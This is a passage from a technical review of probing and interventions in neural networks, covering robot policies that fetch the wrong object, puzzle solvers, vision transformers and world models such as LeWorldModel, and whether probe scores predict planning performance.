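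A probe that ignored the actions predicted the mugs' heights after the movement with an R² of 0.64 and 0.62. With the actions, the R² rose to 0.95 and 0.96 on new episodes. To steer, the researchers computed how a change in the representation would alter the actions through the action head (the small network that outputs them), and moved in the direction that most increased the probe's prediction. They ran the resulting actions in a simulator and compared α = 8 with α = −8:

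| Quantity to increase | Through the action head (mm) | Probe's own direction (mm) | Direction for the current value (mm) | Random (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the robot's hand | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 | 0.6 |
| Height of the white mug | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of the hand to the white mug | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

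Steering through the action head made the quantity rise steadily with α in 138 of 140 test states. After 2.4 seconds of continuous control, the hand was 9 cm from the white mug with α = 16, 20 cm away with α = −16, and 11.8 cm away without steering.

The success of steering through the action head shows that the probe predicts consequences accurately enough to control the robot. It does not show that the policy chooses its actions by predicting where the mugs will go, because the method searches for a change that alters the actions in a useful way, and it could find one even if the policy made no use of such predictions. Steering along the probe's own direction tests use more directly, and the results are mixed. Across seven quantities, it achieved between 4% and 74% of the effect of a direction computed with the simulator. Jeong and colleagues rightly conclude that being able to decode a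 quantity is different from being able to control it.

### Activations the network never produces

An intervention can change behaviour by putting the network into a state that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can easily happen. If all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one activation with the second coordinate of another can give a point as far as 1.41r from the centre.

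They also construct a small network that outputs "A" when its three hidden units add up to more than zero. Inputs of class A activate only the first two units. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation changes the output to "A". In one case, though, only the third unit is active afterward, so the intervention has worked through a unit that plays no part in the network's normal outputs.

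The simplest control is to keep α small enough that the changed activations stay within the range seen in the recordings, and to report how far they moved. A control site also helps. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched two neighbouring positions in a language model, disturbing them about equally. Patching one recovered 24.3% of the effect on the model's stated confidence and patching the other recovered none, so the disturbance alone could not explain the result.

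Grant and colleagues also suggest moving the changed activation to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In their small network this removes the misleading effect, but the network does not classify the resulting mixture as A, although it lies halfway between two class A activations. Even an average of natural activations may be unnatural, so patching whole activations from a real episode is safer.

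### Directions that carry several facts

If the walls in the recordings are red whenever the lamp is to the right, a probe can predict wall colour from z₁ − z₂ instead of z₃. Steering along this "colour" direction then turns the agent round, even though the agent ignores colour. The best remedy is to record episodes in which wall colour and lamp position vary independently. If that is impossible, the researcher can check whether the intervention also changes the outputs of probes for other facts.

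Removal is especially prone to this problem. Amnesic probing assumes that one can erase a fact without erasing anything else, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), more powerful methods erase a fact more completely but may do more unintended damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two alternatives to repeated projection that should remove the target more precisely.

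To test whether removing a fact also destroyed other information, Elazar and colleagues give the fact back as an extra input and retrain only the later layers. For coarse parts of speech, word-prediction accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing fact could account for the lost accuracy. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

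### Backup copies

A network may store the same fact in several places, so changing one copy may have little effect on the agent's behavior. The agent can also infer the fact again from its next observation, which is a good reason to repeat an intervention at every step, as Bush and colleagues did with the "never" vectors. To rule out remaining copies, the researcher can change all the likely sites together and train new probes on later layers to see whether the fact has returned.

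Other parts of a network can also make up for a deletion. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer of a language model increased another layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this by comparing a component's direct contribution to the score of the right answer with how much that score drops when the component is disabled. If a component adds 0.5 to the score but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3.

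This can happen without a backup switching on. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed the signal of a few important neurons by graded amounts while four language models judged whether statements were true. If a backup were switching on, its contribution should stay constant until the signal drops below some level. The contributions of most of the other units they tested changed linearly with the signal instead, and for 52 of 81 units they rose as the signal weakened. Those units had been counteracting the main signal all along, and did so less as it weakened. Distinguishing these explanations takes a series of smaller changes within the natural range rather than a single deletion.

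### A route the model does not normally take

A change to a network can produce exactly the predicted behaviour and still work through the wrong part of the network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit is not connected to the output, and the second is always 0.

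Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but only because the difference in the disconnected first unit has activated the second, which the network never normally uses. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores its input along that direction.

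Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small, which had to identify which of two people in a sentence received something. They trained a direction in one layer to change the answer when patched. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction with no connection to later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Other researchers dispute whether such cases involve an unused route.

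In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose patching the whole state as a standard comparison. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. Training a direction to maximize its effect favours such parts. In their tests, training it to match the natural effect instead removed most of the excess.

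Comparing with the whole state would not catch the problem in the three-unit network, because patching all three units also gives 5. The researcher has to split the direction and patch each unit separately. Patching the first or second unit alone has no effect, while patching the third gives the full change.

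## When stored information does not drive behaviour

The Sokoban agent acts on the plans that probes decode from it. Other networks hold information that a probe recovers easily but has little effect on their behaviour, and some act on information that a probe recovers poorly. The clearest examples among agents are robot policies that fetch the wrong object.

### Robots that fetch the wrong object

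In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed a robot's instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. For example, "pick up the ketchup" became "pick up the milk". The scene and the robot's starting position stayed the same. They tested two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future images as well as actions.

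| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object (%) | Went for the original object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 |

The training data included all the simulated objects, so the failure is unlikely to be due to unfamiliar objects. Jiang and colleagues point out that many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with the same task, so a policy can learn to infer the task from the scene alone.

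The policies do respond to language. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the simulated scenes. In LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%.

### What the probe could read

Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to predict the requested object, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate. But the probes' input was the average activation of the instruction's tokens (words or pieces of words), and those tokens name the object.

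All the instructions used the same template, so only the object's name differed between them. The simulated set has 60 combinations of scene and object but only ten different sentences, each appearing with six scenes. Even the raw word vectors, before the network does any computation, would distinguish these sentences, so the input almost guarantees a high score. The result shows little more than that the network kept the name as it processed the instruction. Jiang and colleagues note that the probe does not show that the policy uses the name or has linked it to the right object in the image.

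A second probe on the same tokens predicted which scene the robot was in, also with near-perfect accuracy. This result is more informative because the instruction does not mention the scene, so information from the image must have reached the instruction tokens.

A probe on the layers that generate the actions would be a harder test. The instruction is not part of these layers' tokens, so a probe could recover the requested object there only if the network had passed it on. The test would need episodes in which the instruction conflicts with the robot's habit, because in ordinary episodes the robot moves towards the requested object, and the object could be decoded from the arm's upcoming movement alone.

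Jiang and colleagues did not train such a probe. Their appendix describes an "action lens", which applies the policy's output layers to the activations of the action tokens after each layer. This gives a rough estimate of the action computed so far. Naming another visible object changed these estimates, and a random sentence changed them more, so the instruction does affect the action layers. But they measured only the size of the change, on one successful episode per policy, so the new actions may have been no closer to the requested object.

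In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) probed the action layers of π0.5. They identified the goal of the task with 76.4% accuracy from the vision-language part of the model and 62.6% from the part that generates actions. Different goals require different movements, so the second score does not show whether the action layers represent the named object or only the direction the arm moves.

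Another of their experiments suggests that these layers represent a place more than an object. The researchers recorded the activations of two late action layers during one task and copied them into π0.5 during another. The policy then followed the first task's movements 99.6% of the time, while random vectors of the same length did no better than chance. In a test on a real arm, the researchers moved the first task's object 10–15 cm from its position during the recording, and the arm still went to that position in all 50 trials.

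### A weak instruction signal

To fetch the right object, a policy has to link the name in the instruction to a region of the image. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this link in world-action models. They trained a linear probe to predict from the activation of one image patch whether the patch belonged to the requested object. They paired each image with several instructions, so the probe could not succeed from the object's appearance alone.

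Guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 51.5% on a model that mostly ignored instructions, and 77.5% after the researchers trained that model on demonstrations in which the same scene came with different instructions. These scores are averages over all layers and nine read-out sites per layer, so some sites may have scored higher. Still, 51.5% is far below the near-perfect scores on instruction tokens, although the two studies probed different models.

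Ji and colleagues suggest that the first model does mark the requested object, but too weakly to overcome its habit. Suppose a scene contains objects A and B, and the robot always goes for B. Let v_A and v_B be the parts of the two objects' activations that depend only on appearance. Let P be an extra component on the habitual object and I an extra component on the requested one. The difference between A's activation and B's is then

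Δ_A = (v_A − v_B) − P + I when the instruction names A, and

Δ_B = (v_A − v_B) − P − I when it names B.

Everything except I cancels when we subtract one from the other, so I = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2.

The researchers computed I from such pairs and added 32 times I to the patches of the requested object, without retraining the model. On a set of picking tasks, success rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, and the gripper reached the requested object in 80.0% of trials, up from 7.0%. Moving the component associated with habit from the usual object to the requested one worked about equally well.

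This is good evidence that later layers respond to the instruction signal, but the experiment scaled the signal to 32 times its natural size. In one layer, the average I had a length of 3.4, and the part of the difference that did not depend on the instruction had a length of 26.1. Scaling I by 32 gives it a length of about 109, which probably takes the activations far outside their normal range. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the signal contributes at its natural strength. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful control.

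A second experiment supports the same explanation without such a push. Ji and colleagues trained the model with an added loss from a linear probe on the image patches, and let the gradient of that loss flow into the network. The average I grew to 14.1 and kept nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.90 between old and new. Success on a wider set of tasks rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. Training changes the whole network, so the stronger signal may not be the only cause of the improvement.

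### A puzzle solver and an image model

The next two studies examine a network that solves puzzles and a network that counts objects in images. Neither is an agent, but the same reasoning applies to agents because probes and interventions work the same way in any network. In an agent, the layers that take the probed activations as input determine the action. Probes may decode unused information more or less often in agents, because this depends on the task and the training.

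*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku puzzles, mazes and the grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The network revises its answer over 16 steps, carrying forward two vectors for each cell, a high-level state and a low-level state. Linear probes on the final high-level state predicted the digit in a Sudoku cell with 98.9% accuracy, whether that digit clashed with another in its row with 88.3% accuracy, and whether the network's route through a maze was valid with 95.7% accuracy.

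Removing the probes' directions barely changed the Sudoku and maze results, and removing random directions had about the same effect. Setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points and the share of valid maze routes by 32.5 points.

Some probe scores are less impressive than they look. The network finds a valid route in about 93% of mazes, so a probe that always answered "valid" would score about 93%, unless the researchers balanced the labels. Similarly, the probe for whether a Sudoku cell was correct scored 82.5%, while the network gets about 82% of cells right. If a probe has learned little beyond the base rate, there is no reason to expect its direction to affect the network's behaviour.

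The removal probably also left much of the information in place. For five facts about mazes, such as whether a cell is a dead end, probes trained with different random seeds were 78–85% accurate but pointed in almost unrelated directions, with average cosines between 0.02 and 0.19. Rodrigues and Kang removed the learned directions only once, not repeatedly as Elazar and colleagues did. Their result shows that these directions have no special importance, but the network may still use the facts.

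*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a network and what affects its output. The researchers trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy. The network has one token for each patch of the image and a summary token that provides the answer. The researchers copied single tokens between an image with two objects and a version with one of them removed. They also trained linear probes to predict the count from one token at a time.

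| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of copying the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Low, but rising | Changes the answer |
| Object | Final | Above 90% | None |
| Summary | Middle | About 90% | None |
| Summary | Final | Above 90% | Changes the answer |

Huang and Chang copied the middle-layer token of the object that appeared in both images. This changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the number of visible objects stayed the same. The token must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

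The object tokens have no effect in the final layers because the answer comes from the summary token, and by then the network has stopped moving the count into it. The summary token has no effect in the middle layers, probably because later layers still write to it. Huang and Chang call this account preliminary. A robot policy can have the same problem if the object's name stays in the instruction tokens while other tokens produce the actions.

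The low probe scores in the middle layers are weaker evidence. The probe was a linear classifier with 768 inputs and ten possible answers, so it had 7,690 parameters but only 750 training images, which may have been too few for it to find the count. The count may also be spread over several tokens. The navigators with a depth camera may be a similar case, since they reached their goals almost every time even though the map probe gave no conclusive result.

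### Five explanations

When a probe decodes a fact but changing the fact's representation does not affect behaviour, at least five explanations are possible. Each predicts a different result in further tests.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The information is left over, and no later layer reads it | Replacing the whole activation at that site with one from another episode never changes behaviour |
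| The network has other copies | Changing one copy does little, but changing all of them together changes behaviour |
| The network reads the fact along a different direction from the probe | Replacing the whole activation changes behaviour as the fact requires, but replacing only the component along the probe's direction does not |
| The information matters only in other situations | The same intervention works when the current observation does not determine the right action |
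| A stronger signal outweighs the information | Behaviour changes as the researcher strengthens the signal or weakens its competitor |

The puzzle solver is an example of the second explanation. In Sudoku, setting the low-level state to zero at any one of the tested steps lowered accuracy by at most 1 point, but doing so at every step lowered it by 19.3 points. The network apparently rebuilds the state at the next step, so a test of single steps alone would have suggested that the network hardly used it.

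Evidence for the third explanation comes from a language model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model followed instructions to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many components, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

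Tiwari and colleagues then deleted features from the activations. In five repetitions, deleting features that ranked highly on both lists changed 10.5% of the answers on average. Deleting the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 5.9%, and deleting random ones changed 1.0%. On held-out statements, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The comparison favours the first group, because its features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. Even so, the results suggest that a probe's direction can combine features the model relies on with others that affect its answers less.

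The robot policies illustrate the fourth explanation. Grant, Zhao and Wang gave several policies an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of trials on LIBERO-Object, where the scene usually reveals the task, but in only 12.0% on LIBERO-Goal, where it does not. A researcher who intervened on the instruction only in LIBERO-Object might find almost no effect and miss how much the policy depends on it in LIBERO-Goal. Not every policy shows this pattern, since SmolVLA failed every LIBERO-Object trial without an instruction.

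These explanations can also be true at the same time. In Ji and colleagues' robots, a habit outweighs the instruction, which would probably matter more in a scene with no habitual target.

### In defence of probing

A network may use a stored fact even when an intervention on it has little effect. In the maze task, setting the low-level state to zero at a single step lowered the share of valid routes by at most 4.5 percentage points. Replacing it with the state from a different maze lowered the share by 43 to 56 points at most of the steps tested. The network may rebuild a missing route more easily than it corrects a wrong one.

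The number of trials matters too. If an intervention changes behaviour with probability p, the chance of seeing no change in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 50 trials without a change, the true rate could still be about 6%. Before concluding that an agent ignores a fact, a researcher should also check that the same kind of intervention changes behaviour when applied to a fact the agent is known to need.

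Knowing that information is present also helps to locate a fault. A robot that fetches the wrong object may have lost the object's name, failed to link the name to the right part of the image, or made the link but still followed its habit. The probes of Jiang and colleagues make the first explanation unlikely for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, so a better language encoder would probably not help. In the models that Ji and colleagues studied, the probe on image patches pointed to a weak link, and strengthening this link through training made the robots much more likely to follow instructions. The training required labels showing where the requested object was in the image, but no new demonstrations.

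For some purposes, such as monitoring, a probe can be useful even if the agent never acts on the information the probe decodes. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) trains linear probes on the activations of π0.5 to monitor the robot while it works. Such a monitor does have to be accurate in the situations the robot encounters.

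## Whether probe scores predict performance

Training an agent on every candidate representation can take weeks, while training a probe can take only minutes. Researchers therefore use probe scores to choose among representations, assuming that the highest-scoring one will also produce the best agent. This held in a study of Atari encoders and in a benchmark of sliding puzzles. However, some world models with high-scoring position probes plan worse than models with lower-scoring probes.

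### Reward and expert-action probes on Atari

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested whether two low-compute linear probes could replace reinforcement learning for comparing encoders. They trained encoders in several ways on 1.5 million Atari frames from a weak, partly trained DQN, then froze them. As in Lee and colleagues' work, the reward probe predicted whether a reward occurred, and the expert-action probe predicted the action of a fully trained DQN.

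To measure performance, the researchers froze each encoder and trained the rest of an agent on top of it. The agent trained for 100,000 steps in each of nine games, equivalent to about two hours of human play per game. Game scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level.

| Encoder size | Reward probe (F1, %) | Expert-action probe (F1, %) | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 52.7 | 24.8 | 0.24 |
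| Medium | 56.2 | 24.4 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 62.2 | 26.9 | 0.35 |
| Medium | 63.4 | 23.2 | 0.37 |
| Medium | 64.9 | 22.7 | 0.34 |
| Medium | 67.4 | 26.2 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 67.7 | 25.8 | 0.83 |
| Large | 69.0 | 27.7 | 0.58 |
| Large | 70.3 | 26.7 | 0.96 |

The rank correlation between the reward probe score and the game score is 0.93 over these nine rows. The expert-action probe predicts the game score less well, with a reported correlation of 0.39.

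Each agent training run took 8 to 12 hours, about 60 times as long as the 10 minutes needed to train a probe. Because game scores vary so much between runs, the researchers trained each agent with ten random seeds, which is why they report that probing takes up to 600 times less computation.

The reward probe separates weak encoders from strong ones better than it ranks the strong ones. Two encoders with F1 scores of 67.4 and 67.7 had game scores of 0.50 and 0.83, while the encoder with an F1 of 69.0 reached only 0.58. The probe is also good at detecting failures. Removing one term from a training loss lowered the reward F1 from 57.3 to 25.9, because the encoder began to give different images nearly the same representation.

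Zhang and colleagues point out that the reward probe is useless for ranking encoders when the reward is too easy to predict. If rewarding states look completely different from all others, even a random encoder will score well.

### Sliding puzzles

de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, turned the eight-tile sliding puzzle into a visual task by replacing the numbers with pieces of a photograph. Each training run draws its photographs from a fixed pool. A larger pool makes the puzzle harder to see but leaves its rules unchanged.

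The researchers trained agents with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, adding various extra losses. They then froze the encoders and trained single-layer probes to predict the arrangement of the tiles. Probe accuracy correlated at r = −0.81 with the number of steps an agent needed to solve 80% of its puzzles, so agents with more accurate probes tended to learn faster. About a third of the variance in the number of steps remains unexplained (r² = 0.66).

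Part of this correlation may come from the size of the pool. With more photographs, probe accuracy falls and learning slows down, so the two would correlate even if the probe could not tell a good method from a bad one. The published figures for a pool of five photographs suggest that it can:

| Agent | Probe accuracy (%) | Steps needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 97.6 | 0.91 |
| SAC with a self-prediction loss | 94.3 | 3.68 |
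| SAC with a VAE | 78.2 | 5.30 |

These are only three of the methods tested. The researchers also probed the encoders after training, so they did not use the scores to forecast performance. Learning quickly may itself give an agent a better encoder. Almost all the agents failed on photographs they had not trained on, so the correlation is with how quickly they learned, not how well the skill transfers.

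Correlations like these support using a probe to discard weak candidates from a set of similar models, but they do not show that raising a model's probe score would improve its performance. The Memory Maze agents that earned more reward after training on object locations are better evidence for that. A correlation may also disappear when the representation is used for a different purpose. The Atari study trained a new network on the frozen representation, much as one trains a probe, but a planner may use the representation quite differently.

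### How LeWorldModel plans

*LeWorldModel* learns from recorded images and actions, without any reward. Its encoder turns each image into a vector z_t, and its predictor estimates the next vector from the current one and the action. The training loss is

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z),

where ẑ_{t+1} is the prediction and Z is a batch of representations. With the prediction error alone, the encoder could map every image to the same vector and make prediction trivial. SIGReg prevents this by pushing the representations towards a Gaussian distribution, spread equally in all directions.

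The model has no policy. To reach a goal, it searches for suitable actions:

1. Encode the current image and an image of the goal, which gives z_1 and z_g.
2. Sample 300 random action sequences.
3. Run the predictor five steps ahead for each sequence. Each step covers five actions.
4. Give each sequence the cost ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared distance between the last predicted representation and the goal's.
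5. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences, sample new ones around them and repeat.
6. Carry out the resulting plan, encode the new image and start again.

A position probe tests only the encoder, which the planner uses in step 1. It does not test whether the predictor is accurate five steps ahead, whether the search finds good actions, or whether a small distance between representations means the agent is near its goal.

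Distances between representations can give a planner the wrong ordering of states even if position is perfectly decodable. Suppose a model represents each cell of a corridor by its position divided by ten and its brightness. The goal is cell 7, with the representation (0.7, 0.6). Cell 6 is under a lamp and has (0.6, 1.0), so its squared distance from the goal is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. Cell 4 has (0.4, 0.6), so its squared distance is 0.3² = 0.09. A linear probe for position would give brightness zero weight, but the planner's distance includes brightness, so the planner treats cell 4 as closer to the goal than cell 6.

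In TwoRoom, an arena with two rooms and a door, LeWorldModel matched or beat PLDM on every position probe. Both models had a Pearson r of 0.996 with a linear probe and 1.000 with an MLP probe. But LeWorldModel reached about 87% of its goals, compared with 97–100% for PLDM and DINO-WM, even though DINO-WM had by far the worst linear probe results.

The paper concludes that missing information does not cause the gap and suggests that the predictor or the planning procedure does. It also suggests that SIGReg is a poor fit for TwoRoom, because so little varies in the environment that its representations cannot easily fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian. These explanations are compatible, since SIGReg could distort distances in the representation without removing information about position.

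The gap also appears in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz, 2026), which independently tested the released LeWorldModel on ten sets of 50 TwoRoom episodes. The model reached 85.6% of the goals, compared with 99.8% for DINO-WM and 25.2% for random actions.

### Mismatches in other tasks

In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four world models and measured their probe scores and planning performance. Their own model, Delta-JEPA, replaces SIGReg with a loss for predicting the actions taken from the change between two representations. For each task, the table gives the Pearson r of a linear probe for a relevant fact and the share of goals reached.

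| Model | TwoRoom: agent's position (r) | TwoRoom: goals (%) | Reacher: joint positions (r) | Reacher: goals (%) | Cube: cube's position (r) | Cube: goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 0.960 | 93.7 | 0.879 | 64.3 | 0.860 | 57.3 |
| Sub-JEPA | 0.907 | 90.6 | 0.446 | 81.0 | 0.835 | 62.7 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.950 | 74.9 | 0.586 | 79.9 | 0.765 | 64.1 |
| Delta-JEPA | 0.998 | 100.0 | 0.537 | 81.3 | 0.983 | 79.3 |

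In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target configuration. PLDM had by far the best probe score for the joints and the best for the position of the arm's tip (r = 0.992), but it was the worst at planning. In TwoRoom, Sub-JEPA had a worse probe score than LeWorldModel but reached the goal 16 percentage points more often. In the cube task, Delta-JEPA was best at both probing and planning, but the other three models' ranking by probe score was the reverse of their ranking by planning.

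The researchers also trained a probe that might suit a planner better, decoding the change in the agent's position from the change between consecutive representations. In TwoRoom, Delta-JEPA clearly stood out on this probe, with an r of 0.992, but Sub-JEPA (0.674) still scored below LeWorldModel (0.765).

Some probe scores do match planning performance. Oberweger and colleagues adapted LeWorldModel and Delta-JEPA to point clouds, sets of 3D points like those from a laser scanner. Position probes scored well on both models in every task. In Push-T, where the block must also end up at the right angle, a linear probe for the angle had an R² of 0.89 on the LeWorldModel version and 0.66 on the Delta-JEPA version. The LeWorldModel version also reached more of its goals, 83.6% compared with 70.8%.

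This fits the idea that a probe should target what success requires. But the researchers compared only two models and offered the explanation after seeing the planning results. With enough probe targets, one will usually match the ranking. Success in Reacher also depends on the joint positions, yet the probe for them ranked the models almost backwards.

### What the reproduction found

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, the August 2026 reproduction of LeWorldModel, shows that a position probe can reveal little about the rest of the system. An early training run gave the predictor only one of every five actions, so its input did not determine how far the agent would move. A later run supplied all five and also corrected the scaling of the images and actions. Prediction error on held-out data fell by a factor of 36, but the position probe's R² barely changed, from 0.9977 to 0.9971.

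The probe's score also didn't reflect the 32-pixel debugging images that made planning worse than random, because the researcher gave those images only to the planner and scored the probe on real frames.

A third fault was in a normalisation layer, which rescales activations using stored statistics. The statistics were out of date, which inflated the validation loss by a factor of up to 300. The fault did not show up in the position probe's results because the probe rescales its inputs, but it can affect a planner that measures raw distances. On a model whose statistics were already nearly correct, updating them changed the loss by less than 2% but changed the outcome of 7 of 50 planning episodes.

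The probe scores depended on the protocol. In the training logs, the later run scored about 0.05 lower than the early one, but the gap almost vanished when the researcher fixed the normalisation and tested both encoders on the same frames. According to the reproduction, the gap in the logs arose because those probes were trained on so few frames that the penalty on large weights strongly affected the result.

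Planning success depended on the protocol even more. The released LeWorldModel reached 84% of its goals when each goal was a frame recorded 25 steps after the start. On the same 50 episodes, it reached only 8% when the goal was the target the recorded agent had been heading for, even with three times as many steps. The encoder was the same in both tests, so no probe score for it could have predicted both results.

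Measuring the predictor directly did not solve the problem either. The reproduction compared three models by their error in predicting one step ahead, where an error of 1 is no better than assuming that nothing moves:

| Model | One-step error | Goals 25 steps ahead (%) | Goals 100 steps ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early retrained model | 0.829 | 78 | 54 |
| Released model | 0.410 | 84 | 12 |
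| Corrected retrained model | 0.116 | 94 | 20 |
| Random actions | – | 18 | 0 |

All of these tests allowed 50 steps. For near goals, models that predicted better also planned better. For distant goals, the least accurate model planned best, while the other two overshot and finished further from the goal on average than random actions did. The early model also received one past frame instead of three, so prediction accuracy may not explain the difference in planning.

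Every model in the reproduction comes from a single training seed, and most planning figures come from 50 episodes. Even the difference between 94% and 84% could be chance (p = 0.06). Results can also depend heavily on which model is tested. In another experiment, the researcher had predicted that planning would work better when the goal was in the same room, and found an advantage of 39 percentage points on one model. On the corrected model, the advantage was −6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

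### Choosing probe targets

The best probe target depends on what the representation is for.

| Intended use | What to probe for | What to check separately |
|---|---|---|
| Training a policy on a frozen encoder | Reward, expert actions, objects that affect the reward | Whether the best few candidates learn well |
| Planning towards a goal image | Every fact that defines success, in encoded and predicted representations | Whether distance reflects closeness to the goal |
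| Acting from memory | Facts that are out of view | Whether changing the memory changes behaviour |
| Monitoring an agent | The event the monitor must detect | Accuracy in new conditions, including failures |

A researcher can train a probe on a planner's encoded images and then apply it, without retraining, to the representations the planner predicts five steps ahead. If the probe's error rises sharply, the predictor probably no longer encodes the information the probe was trained to read, or encodes it in a different part of the representation.

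Distance should be tested separately, for example by comparing the distance between two representations with the length of the shortest route between the two places. In TwoRoom, that route may go through the door. In one early model from the reproduction, points in different rooms were 1.79 times as far apart in the representation as equally distant points in the same room. The wall therefore affected distances in that model, but this does not show that they matched route lengths.

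### What to publish

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable without the details. For the position of the robot's gripper in the cube task, a linear probe on LeWorldModel had an r of 0.991 in the original paper and 0.739 in *Delta-JEPA*. The second paper retrained the model for 50 epochs instead of 10, so the model may differ as well as the probe. A useful report of a probe score includes:

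- the number of frames, the policy that recorded them and how the researcher split them
- the read-out site, the type of probe, its regularisation and the scaling of the labels
- the model's checkpoint and training seed, and the resolution and scaling of its input images
- the score of an untrained network on the same frames

A planning score should be reported with the distance to the goal, the step limit, the number of episodes and how the researcher chose them. The reproduction cites an appendix to *LeWorldModel* that gives 100 steps to the goal and a limit of 150, while the released code uses 25 and 50. Another version of the appendix gives the same values as the code. The released model reaches 14% of its goals with a distance of 100 and a limit of 150, and 84% with a distance of 25 and a limit of 50.

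### When to measure performance directly

Probes save the most work when the alternative is to train many agents. On Atari, it makes sense to discard the encoders with the lowest reward-probe scores and train agents on the rest. When the remaining scores are within a point or two of each other, the probe can't reliably pick the best encoder.

Probing saves much less time when the agent is a world model that plans, because the model is already trained and only has to be run. In the reproduction, 50 planning episodes took 15 to 60 minutes on a laptop. At a success rate near 87%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 50 episodes and 1.5 with 500. Researchers comparing how well models plan should therefore run the planner, with the same images, goal distances and step limits as in the intended use. They should also run random actions on the same episodes as a baseline. In Oberweger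 and colleagues' tests, random actions reached 46% of the goals in the cube task, so a planner that reaches 57% there is only 11 percentage points better than chance.
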